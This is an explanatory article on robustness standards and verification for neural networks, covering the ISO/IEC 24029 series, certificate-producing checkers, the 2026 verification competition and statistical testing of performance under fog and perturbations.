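# Robustness evaluation standards for neural networks: single models and multi-network systems

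## What robustness means and how networks are combined

Robustness is the ability of a neural network, or of a system that contains neural networks, to maintain its level of performance when conditions change. A network that reads signs correctly in clear weather but fails in light fog is not robust. Neural networks are hard to explain and respond non-linearly to their inputs, so a small change in input can cause a large, unexpected change in output. Researchers and standards bodies have developed many ways to test or prove robustness, but most of these evaluate one network at a time, and deployed systems often combine several.

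The definition of robustness used here follows *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021), an overview from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It requires performance to hold "under any circumstances", which is broad enough to include hardware failure, though the overview mainly deals with changes in the input data. The definition also covers "an AI system", while the title names only neural networks, so it can apply to a product with six networks as a whole.

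### A network as a function

An image classifier is a mathematical function. Its input x is a list of d numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and its output is a list of m scores, one for each class the network can name. The prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score. In the notation of Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*:

f: ℝᵈ → ℝᵐ, and F(x) = argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x)

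Many of the standard test cases come from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes (m = 10). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network takes d = 3,072 input values.

A perturbation is a change to the input, from x to some x'. Its size depends on how one measures distance. Many researchers take the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm), others the ordinary straight-line distance (the ℓ₂ norm). They then fix a limit ε and ask about all the inputs within it. Mangal and colleagues call a classifier ε-locally robust at x if

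F(x') = F(x) for every x' with ||x' − x|| ≤ ε.

Local robustness is hard to establish because it must hold for every allowed change to an input. A common limit for CIFAR-10 lets each value change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Each of the 3,072 values can then take as many as 17 levels, which gives roughly 10^3,780 different pictures around a single photograph. That is too many to test, so a claim of local robustness needs a proof. A program that looks for such a proof is called a checker, and its positive result is called a certificate. A checker is sound if it never certifies an input at which the classifier is not robust. A sound checker may still fail to certify an input at which the classifier is robust.

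The definition of local robustness does not require the output to be correct, so a classifier that labels every image "frog" is locally robust everywhere but useless. ISO/IEC uses "stability" for an output that stays the same, and warns in the overview that neither stability nor robustness guarantees the other. Researchers therefore measure certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and the checker also certifies.

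A certificate is also local, meaning that it covers only the inputs close to one image. A global property would have to hold for all possible inputs. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), engineers can specify such a property when the inputs have a physical meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, but they struggle to do so for raw pixels.

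A network is meant to handle a set of inputs larger than one image but smaller than all possible inputs. ISO/IEC calls this set the domain and describes it by attributes. In one of its examples, a face detector typically needs faces that are at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% visible. Without a stated domain, "robust" means very little. The 2021 overview rejects the goal of being robust to inputs unlike the training data as too vague, because the same network could meet it fully on one set of unfamiliar inputs and fail it completely on another.

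### Accuracy, bad weather and attackers

Accuracy is the chance of a right answer on ordinary inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set it beside two measures of robustness, where y is the correct label and the probability P runs over the usual test data:

- accuracy: P(f(x) = y)
- corruption robustness: the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over corruptions c
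- adversarial robustness: the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all changes δ smaller than a budget b

The corruptions are things like fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, weighted by how often they occur in the world. They have no aim, and an average is a fair summary of the harm they do. An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, so the relevant figure is the worst case. (Read literally, the third formula makes one δ serve for all images. Real attackers usually choose a new one for each image, which is harsher.)

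The gap between accuracy and robustness is large even in networks trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, with the limit of 8 steps, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists such networks as 82% to 94% accurate on unaltered images and 27% to 64% accurate after AutoAttack, a fixed set of attack programs. The second range is empirical robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after a given attack. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find failures that AutoAttack missed.

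Anyone who calls a network robust has to say what kind of change it withstands, because a good result against attackers does not show that the network can handle natural changes such as bad weather, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a network substantially more stable under common perturbations that were not designed to fool it.

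### Pipelines, ensembles and cascades

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, describe a camera system for autonomous railway maintenance vehicles that contains six networks. One is a detector that looks ahead of the vehicle for objects such as signals, road crossings and the poles that carry the overhead wire. The other five are specialist classifiers. When the detector finds a speed sign, the system runs the classifier that reads the speed limit, and when it finds a main signal, the system runs a different one. The designers preferred several small networks to a large one because the vehicle's computer has little power to spare.

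This arrangement is a **pipeline**: networks in sequence, each taking the output of an earlier one as its input.

`camera image → detector → speed sign → speed-sign classifier → "40"`

The railway pipeline also branches, because the detector's label determines which classifier runs next. If the detector mislabels a sign, the wrong classifier processes it, and if the detector misses a sign, no classifier does.

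In an **ensemble**, several networks receive the same input and the system averages their outputs or puts them to a vote.

`speed sign → classifiers A, B and C side by side → vote → "40"`

No member of an ensemble depends on another's output. Chowdhury and D'Souza also tried their method on an ensemble of three image classifiers, partly because the lack of links between members made it a simple check. Mangal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ensemble. The first averages the members' internal scores, and so amounts to one large network. The second uses only each member's final answer and certificate.

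A **cascade** tries its networks in order. A rule decides at each step whether to accept the answer or pass the input on.

`speed sign → classifier A → accept? yes: "40"; no: → classifier B → "40"`

The cascades that Mangal and colleagues studied return the first answer that comes with a certificate, or the last classifier's answer if none does. Other designs accept an answer when the network's confidence is high enough, so a small network can handle the easy cases and a bigger one the difficult cases.

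Designers can combine all of these arrangements. The railway detector could pass the speed signs it finds to an ensemble or a cascade, and the whole system would still be a pipeline.

### Component tests and end-to-end tests

An engineer can test the railway system at two levels. In a component test, the engineer gives the speed-sign classifier alone pictures of signs with fog added and counts the correct answers. In an end-to-end test, the engineer gives the system a whole camera image with fog added and checks only the final output.

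Chowdhury and D'Souza point out that component tests and end-to-end tests each miss something. If fog hides a sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier never runs, so its component score stays perfect. The end-to-end test catches the failure, but the engineer sees only a missing speed limit and cannot tell which network to repair. Component tests also cannot reveal faults that arise only when the networks interact, such as when the detector frames signs slightly off-centre and the classifier is sensitive to that offset.

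### Standards, laws, benchmarks and competitions

ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here means that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantive issue, so it does not require unanimity. An International Standard takes about three years on average to develop, which is a long time in machine learning.

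Standards, unlike laws, are voluntary. A regulator can make a standard compulsory by writing it into legislation, but only within its own jurisdiction. Albania and Malaysia have done this with toy safety standards.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method, and researchers can publish one without anybody's approval. *RobustBench* (2020) is a benchmark that publicly ranks more than 120 image classifiers, mostly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A competition adds entrants, a deadline and a referee. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a contest that ranked thirteen checkers rather than the networks being checked. Each task, or "instance", consisted of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers call a set of related instances a "benchmark".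 A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150 points.

The standards covered here tell an organisation how to carry out and document an assessment, but they do not rank networks. In its 2021 overview, ISO/IEC lets the organisation set the goals and the pass mark, reasoning that different situations call for different ones.

The main standards on the subject form the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Their author is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which is subcommittee 42, on artificial intelligence, of the joint technical committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. National standards bodies send the experts, and the American one, ANSI, provides the secretariat. The subcommittee dates from 2017. ISO lists two railway committees among the many groups with access to its documents. The series has three parts:

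- Part 1 (2021), an overview of the available methods. It is a technical report, a type of document that ISO uses to inform readers and not to set requirements.
- Part 2 (2023), an International Standard on formal methods.
- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), a draft on statistical methods.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

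The later parts take their titles from a division ISO/IEC made in the overview. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data and compare it with a threshold. To judge robustness, the evaluator measures performance on a reference set and again on data that represent the changed conditions, and calls the system robust if the drop is small enough. For the speed-sign classifier, the evaluator could use a few thousand sign pictures, with and without fog. The result is reproducible, but a different test set can give a different verdict.

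Formal methods aim to prove that a property holds throughout a domain. The evaluator asks whether the system always stays within certain bounds and, when conditions change, whether they still fall inside that domain. A local robustness certificate is a small example whose domain is the ε-neighbourhood of one image.

Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. One example would be a field trial in which the maintenance vehicle runs on a real line in November while an experienced driver watches the readings. ISO/IEC classifies such trials separately from statistical methods because they involve subjective assessment and another team may not be able to reproduce them.

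All of these methods fit into one workflow. The organisation states its robustness goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the organisation returns to an earlier step. ISO/IEC cautions that test data are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything, that proofs usually need approximations because the networks are so large, and that no method measures robustness as a whole. Evaluators therefore combine several partial indicators.

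Even if each network in the railway system passes this workflow, the engineers still don't know how well the whole system will perform. Suppose that in separate fog tests the detector finds 95% of speed signs and the classifier reads 95% correctly. If the failures are independent, the system reads about 90% of the signs (0.95 × 0.95). If the same thick patches of fog defeat both networks, the failures overlap and the figure can be as high as 95%. But if the engineers tested the classifier on neatly centred pictures and the detector supplies badly framed ones in fog, the system could do far worse than 90%, even though both test reports are correct.

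## Proving that one network is robust

A proof covers every input in a stated set, while a test report on the speed-sign classifier covers only the pictures that somebody tried. Under ISO/IEC's 2023 standard on formal methods, the engineer writes a model of the network that includes every possible behaviour, expresses the requirement as a mathematical statement, and then runs a checker on both. The run ends in a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or an inconclusive result.

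An inconclusive result is no evidence against the network, since the checker may simply be too coarse or too slow.

### Four properties

ISO/IEC names four properties that an engineer might want to prove, and adds that the list is not exhaustive.

Stability questions are about whether the output stays the same. They can be closed ("is the variation under this threshold?") or open ("what is the largest stable domain?"). For the speed-sign classifier, a closed question is whether it still outputs "40" when every colour value moves by up to 2 steps. The open version is how far the values can move before the output changes. ISO/IEC's 2021 overview calls this the "maximum stable space".

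A property can be used in an assessment once it has a criterion, which is a rule for reaching a judgment. The 2023 text requires a stability criterion to define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected stability property. The criterion must hold throughout the domain, so a perfect score on a validation set, however large, does not satisfy it. Engineers can also use a criterion to compare two networks if both perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective for each. These were conditions for a fair comparison in ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of the standard and became requirements in the 2023 text.

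Stability criteria also require knowing beforehand that the output should stay the same. ISO/IEC therefore recommends them for decisions such as classification. It advises against using them for chaotic systems, except to compare networks, because a tiny change in the input to such systems should cause a large change in the output.

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. The engineer works out how much it varies and which inputs are responsible, then compares the result with what the system was expected to do. If the aim is to show that the output stays within bounds, the analysis must cover a whole domain. This suits networks that output a number, such as an estimate of how long an aircraft part will last. (A note in the 2023 text has a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts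 the definition above it. The 2022 draft has it the right way round, so this looks like an editing slip.)

Relevance is a ranking of the inputs by their effect on the output. In a picture of a speed sign, the pixels of the digits should rank above the pixels of the sky. To judge the ranking, an engineer needs an independent view of which inputs should matter.

Reachability applies to a network that controls an agent, and concerns whether the agent can reach a given set of states in a given environment, for instance whether the maintenance vehicle could ever pass a stop signal. The engineer has to specify those states and model the vehicle and the track as well as the network. The 2022 draft has clauses on all four properties but formally defines only stability and sensitivity. The 2023 text added definitions of relevance and reachability.

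Most proofs in practice are about local stability, because it is the easiest property to specify. In ISO/IEC's example, a network must give a picture of a car the same label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. Engineers can also prove global properties when a network has few inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe one set of 12 queries about controllers with two to six inputs, in which the safety property must hold everywhere in a bounded state space. Three checkers settled all 12.

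### Solvers

A network with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
y  = h2 − h1
```

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The class stays the same as long as the score y is positive. Both inputs start at 0.5, which gives a y of 0.5. The engineer wants to know whether y stays positive when each input can change by up to a radius r.

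A solver takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or establishes that none exist. The engineer writes constraints that describe a counterexample: the input is within the radius, the network's equations hold, and y ≤ 0. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and if none exist, the network is robust within that radius.

The ReLUs are the difficult part, since each behaves in two different ways. With r = 0.2, the difference z = x1 − x2 lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so h1 could be in either state. A mixed-integer solver handles this with a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

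```
h1 ≥ 0,   h1 ≥ z,   h1 ≤ 0.4a,   h1 ≤ z + 0.4(1 − a)
```

Setting a = 0 forces h1 to be 0, and a = 1 forces it to equal z. The other ReLU needs no switch, because x1 + x2 − 0.5 is at least 0.1 throughout the domain. The solver tries both settings and finds no input with y ≤ 0, which proves that y > 0 throughout the domain.

This encoding is exact, but every undecided ReLU can double the number of combinations. Twenty can produce up to about a million combinations, and 300 up to about 10^90. Solvers reduce the work by ruling out many combinations at once. NeuralSAT, a checker from George Mason University, records each combination that leads to a contradiction so that it doesn't explore it again. Even so, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, uses a mixed-integer solver only for smaller networks.

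### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation avoids the combinations by running the network on a set of inputs instead of a single input. The engineer supplies a set, and the method returns another set that is certain to contain every possible output. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lowest and a highest value for each quantity and pushes both through the network:

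```
r = 0.1:  x1, x2 in [0.4, 0.6]
          x1 − x2       in [−0.2, 0.2]  →  h1 in [0, 0.2]
          x1 + x2 − 0.5 in [0.3, 0.7]   →  h2 in [0.3, 0.7]
          y in [0.3 − 0.2, 0.7 − 0] = [0.1, 0.7]
```

The lowest possible score is above zero, so this is a proof for radius 0.1. With radius 0.2 the same steps fail:

```
r = 0.2:  x1, x2 in [0.3, 0.7]
          x1 − x2       in [−0.4, 0.4]  →  h1 in [0, 0.4]
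          x1 + x2 − 0.5 in [0.1, 0.9]   →  h2 in [0.1, 0.9]
          y in [0.1 − 0.4, 0.9 − 0] = [−0.3, 0.9]
```

The interval now includes negative scores, so the result is inconclusive. No input produces a score of −0.3, because that would need both h2 = 0.1, which requires both inputs to be 0.3, and h1 = 0.4, which requires x1 to be 0.7. The interval calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent even though they depend on the same inputs, and in a deep network such errors can build up from layer to layer.

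Tighter methods keep some of that record. Linear bound propagation, the basis of α,β-CROWN, bounds each quantity by a formula in the inputs. For z between −0.4 and 0.4, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line 0.5z + 0.2, so

y ≥ (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.2) = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.7.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.3, where it equals −0.1. That is closer to the truth than −0.3 but still inconclusive. Other checkers use other shapes. CORA, from Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, push zonotopes (symmetric bodies with flat faces) through the network, while NNV and nnenum use more flexible "star sets". A closer fit generally takes more computing time.

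All these bounds are sound when the software computes them correctly, because the returned set contains every possible output. They are not complete. A complete checker, given unlimited time, settles every query with a proof or a counterexample.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes cheap bounds complete by dividing an inconclusive query into cases. With radius 0.2 the only undecided ReLU is h1, so two cases are enough:

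- If x1 ≤ x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.1.
- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and y = 2x2 − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust within radius 0.2. In the second case, the bound is positive only because the checker keeps formulas and x1 cancels out. Plain intervals would still give a bound of −0.3 in that case.

The checker can also divide the inputs. In the example, plain intervals give a conclusive result if the checker cuts the square of possible inputs into quarters and keeps quartering the pieces that remain inconclusive. This takes three rounds of quartering and ends with 22 squares. PyRAT divides the inputs for smaller problems and the ReLUs for larger networks. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of every input once would give 2^3,072 pieces.

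For any radius r up to 0.25 in this example, intervals give a lower bound of 0.5 − 4r on the score, the straight line gives 0.5 − 3r, and the true minimum is 0.5 − 2r. Intervals therefore prove robustness for radii below 0.125, and the line does so for radii below about 0.167. Branch and bound proves it for every radius below 0.25, which answers the open stability question. At radius 0.3, the input x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0.2 is a counterexample, with h1 = 0.6, h2 = 0.5 and a score of −0.1.

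A checker usually tries an attack first, since one counterexample ends the search. If the attack fails, the checker computes bounds, splits an undecided ReLU into cases, and computes bounds again for each case. It drops each case it proves and stops when no cases remain, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. Checkers that fail typically run out of time, because the number of cases can grow as fast as the number of combinations a solver may have to check.

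The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark produced by a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### The 2026 competition

Cordeiro, Daggitt, Girard-Satabin and colleagues count more than a dozen checkers in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). The best comparison of them is the annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues ran the 2026 entries on rented machines of equal cost. The queries used a shared language, VNN-LIB, whose new version 2.0 can also describe several networks at once. Whoever proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each query, within a total of six hours, and entries earned no bonus for speed.

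A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a single error cancelled fifteen successes. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which gave every benchmark equal weight. The main track had 24 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, with 3,373 queries in total. Six more benchmarks formed an extended track.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers | Score (of 2,400) |
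|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665.3 |

The winner settled 94% of the queries. Vibecheck came second on both tracks. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it over two months. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs one standard attack and then linear bound propagation with no splitting, finished ninth. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the winner's advantage comes from finding more proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simple bounds, because the proposers of several benchmarks had removed the queries that such bounds could settle.

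The penalty changed the ranking on one benchmark, in which the α,β-CROWN team had hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Their tool answered 59 of the 60 queries correctly and one incorrectly, for 440 points. Vibecheck answered 53 correctly with no errors and scored 530.

Verification of small networks has improved greatly. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

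For larger networks, the number of parameters (adjustable weights) is a poor guide to how hard verification is. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though in some of them only a single pixel could change. It settled 123 of 200 on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, where every colour value could move by 1 step. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. On a cut-down object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 queries that at least one box would still identify the right object.

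The closest match to the railway's speed-sign classifier was a set of three networks that classify German road signs. Their weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1 to save memory and power. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and no tool proved robustness for any query.

### What certificates cost

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied six image classifiers whose training had aimed at making proofs possible. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture:

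| Test pictures and limit | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

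Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since some of the undecided pictures may also be safe. At 2 steps, certified robust accuracy is 66.0% for the standard network and 60.3% for the wide one. If every undecided picture were safe, their true robust accuracy would be 72.6% and 74.6%. The certificates therefore do not show which network is more robust, and a more powerful checker could reverse the order.

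Making networks provably robust also lowers their accuracy. At 8 steps, Kaulen's networks classify about 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 82% to 94% for the attack-trained networks in VanillaBench, which have no proofs of robustness.

### Checking the checkers

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. A tool that reports that a property holds usually provides nothing as easy to check. When two tools disagreed, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reported a violation. If its counterexample was valid, the other tool was wrong. A tool that wrongly reported that a property held therefore lost points only if a competitor found a valid counterexample.

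This rule left one result hard to interpret. ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries on the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. It proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where the winner proved 127, and received ten penalties elsewhere. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, or it may be unsound on them. The competition could not show which, because the proposers had removed nearly every picture with a known counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound checkers.

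One remedy is to use queries with known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester converted 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple made 14 errors. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a checkable proof with every positive answer.

Rounding can affect even the checking of a counterexample. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so a tool and the organisers' software can compute slightly different scores from the same input. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance. But this meant that one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would be right under the rules. In the two-input example with radius 0.24996, the lowest score is 0.00008, so the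 property holds. With a tolerance of 0.0001, that score would count as "not positive", and the input that produces it would be a counterexample.

In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and they recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software. The counterexample was valid if the recomputed output violated the property exactly. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise tools that had reported a proof. They call this a compromise, because their reference software also rounds its numbers.

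### What a proof leaves out

Each certificate applies only to the area around one picture, so the 66.0% in Kaulen's table is proven for 10,000 particular pictures but is only an estimate for new ones. If the new pictures come from the same source, the sampling error is about 0.9 percentage points either way. If they don't, the error can't be quantified. One of the road-sign networks correctly classifies 96% of German test signs but 82% of Chinese signs from the classes the two countries share, and certificates around German pictures provide no information about that drop.

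A proof also covers only the perturbations in the query. A query that lets each colour value change by at most 2 steps does not cover fog, rotation or mud on the sign. Engineers can write queries for some natural changes, but the provable range may be tiny. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. For text, one team generated rewordings of each sentence, turned each rewording into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The guarantee does not cover a rewording that falls outside the box, even if it means the same thing.

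The last gap is that many checkers model the network as computing with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step and its result can depend on the order of operations. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. PyRAT allows for rounding when it runs on a conventional processor. A bigger difference can arise at deployment, when engineers adapt a network to particular hardware. ISO/IEC warns in the 2025 draft of Part 3 that a change in numerical accuracy can affect robustness, and requires the assessment to cover the change in each operation and any reordering, where applicable. If the railway's engineers prove the speed-sign classifier robust and then round its weights to 8 bits to save power, the proof does not cover the rounded network that the vehicle runs.

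## Measuring one network's robustness with data and attacks

A certificate covers only small changes to one picture, so engineers have to test the speed-sign classifier on foggy pictures to learn how it performs in fog. The draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, describes how to do this. It dates from December 2025, and ISO/IEC closed the vote on 28 April 2026. ISO/IEC still lists the standard as under development, so its requirements could change before publication.

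### Inside and outside the domain

The draft distinguishes in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the network's intended domain, from out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, which concerns inputs from outside that domain or familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English test its in-domain robustness. Austrian German tests its OOD robustness, as does a change from equal numbers of male and female speakers to 80% male.

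The organisation has to document the domain and state which kind of robustness it is assessing. If the maintenance vehicle is supposed to run in fog, fog is in-domain for the speed-sign classifier. ISO/IEC counts resistance to attackers as in-domain too.

A system can also be robust because it hands control to an operator when an input looks strange. The assessment may then measure how reliably the system detects such inputs.

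### Performance drop and failure rate

The draft describes five kinds of measure. An organisation can base a verdict on performance drop, failure rate on targeted tests or probability of violation. ISO/IEC recommends using the other two, separability and curvature, only to compare networks.

Performance drop is performance in normal conditions minus performance in the changed conditions. Failure rate is the share of tests a network fails, where each test alters an input in a known way and checks the response. ISO/IEC takes its examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. In one, swapping two neighbouring letters should leave the output unchanged. In another, adding a cheerful phrase to a text should not make a sentiment classifier much less confident that the text is positive. Tests like these compare two outputs (a metamorphic relation), so they don't need labelled data.

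The two measures can give quite different numbers on the same pictures. Suppose that the engineers photograph 1,000 speed signs in clear weather and again in fog:

| | Correct in fog | Wrong in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in clear weather | 860 | 80 |
| Wrong in clear weather | 20 | 40 |

Fog lowers the classifier's accuracy by 6 points, from 94% to 88%. But its output changes for at least 100 of the 1,000 signs, including 20 that it reads correctly only in fog, so its failure rate on a stability test is at least 10%.

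ISO/IEC describes three types of dataset for these measures:

- A common dataset is a single collection of ordinary inputs, which the engineer can alter automatically, for instance by adding computer-generated fog.
- Instance-level contrastive data are pairs that differ only in the condition under test, like the two photographs of each sign above.
- Set-level contrastive data are two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which can differ in size and source.

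Separate collections are usually easier to gather but harder to interpret. If the foggy pictures come from a different railway line, dirtier signs might explain part of the drop in performance. Paired pictures avoid this problem, but someone has to photograph every sign twice or trust that artificial fog resembles real fog. Either way, the organisation must document and justify how it selected, generated or altered the data.

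ISO/IEC also lists cross-validation and bootstrap resampling, in which developers retrain a network many times on different selections of the data and measure how much the results vary. These methods mainly test the training procedure. The vehicle runs only one network, which could be more or less robust than the average network the procedure produces.

### The threshold

The organisation must set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the context of use and existing good practice, and justify the choice in writing. The network counts as robust if the measured drop or failure rate is below the threshold. The draft contains no numerical thresholds, so two organisations could test the same network on the same pictures, reach opposite verdicts and both comply.

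Setting the threshold beforehand at least stops an organisation from picking one that its network has already met. The draft weakens this protection by letting the organisation set the threshold as late as the development stage, using a baseline performance evaluation.

Suppose that the threshold for the speed-sign classifier is a drop of 5 points. Its measured drop is 6, so it fails. But a new sample of pictures would give a slightly different drop. If the clear and foggy pictures were two separate sets of 1,000, the standard error would be

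√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 1000) ≈ 0.0127, or 1.27 points.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 3.5 to 8.5 points. It includes the 5-point threshold, so the result does not establish whether the true drop is above or below 5. A network with a true drop of 6 points would measure below 5, and pass, in about one test in five.

Pairs reduce the uncertainty, because the same signs appear in both conditions. For the table above, the standard error is

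√((0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06²) / 1000) ≈ 0.0098, or 0.98 points,

and the interval is 4.1 to 7.9 points, which still includes 5. To get the margin down to 1 point, the engineers would need about 3,700 pairs, or about 6,200 pictures in each of two separate sets.

The draft's threshold rule does not account for sampling error. To do so, an organisation could either pass a network only if the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, or fail it only if the whole interval is above. The speed-sign classifier passes only under the second, more lenient rule. A safety assessment should use the stricter rule, and the organisation should record that rule along with the threshold.

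The problem gets worse when the engineers divide the domain, because the draft requires them to evaluate each part against its own threshold. With the same accuracies but only 100 clear and 100 foggy pictures taken at night, the margin would be almost 8 points either way.

Performance drop does not reflect a network's initial accuracy. If fog lowers one sign classifier's accuracy from 80% to 78% and another's from 94% to 88%, the first has the smaller drop but reads fewer signs correctly in fog. A standard that limits the drop therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy.

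### Duties over the network's life

The draft attaches duties to each stage of the life cycle:

| Stage | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Inception | Specifies the robustness objectives, metrics and perturbations, and normally the thresholds |
| Design and development | Describes the data, and sets thresholds for any newly identified risks |
| Verification and validation | Tests each part of the domain, with perturbations separately where possible and in meaningful combinations |
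| Deployment | Checks whether new hardware or software breaks the thresholds (a recommendation) |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collects representative data and tests against the same thresholds |
| Re-evaluation | Repeats the earlier assessments and documents how the network and its domain have changed |
| Retirement | Carries out a final assessment for the record (a recommendation) |

If the network keeps learning after deployment, the organisation must test each updated version on both the old and the new data. How often the organisation tests a deployed network depends on the risk.

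Testing combinations of perturbations could require many images. Ten perturbations form 45 pairs, so testing each pair on 1,000 images would require 45,000 images. ISO/IEC requires testing only "meaningful" combinations and lets the organisation decide which those are.

### Probability of violation

The probability of violation is the chance that a randomly chosen perturbation breaks a stated property, such as local robustness. The network counts as robust if the estimated probability is below a critical probability the organisation set beforehand.

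A test without failures does not show that the probability is zero. If each test fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a network passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1%. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The tests must be independent random draws from the conditions of interest, so 300 consecutive video frames of the same sign provide little more evidence than one frame.

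Multi-level splitting can estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer tests than random sampling. The program keeps the tenth of its samples that came closest to failing, generates new samples around them, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach failures, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 samples per round, this needs only thousands of runs of the network.

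Even an accurate estimate is a poor measure of robustness to an attacker, who doesn't choose perturbations at random. The two-input network in the example on proofs is robust for every radius below 0.25. At radius 0.251, about 0.2% of the possible inputs are counterexamples, and 300 random tests would miss all of them 55% of the time. An attack that follows the slope of the score finds a counterexample in a single step.

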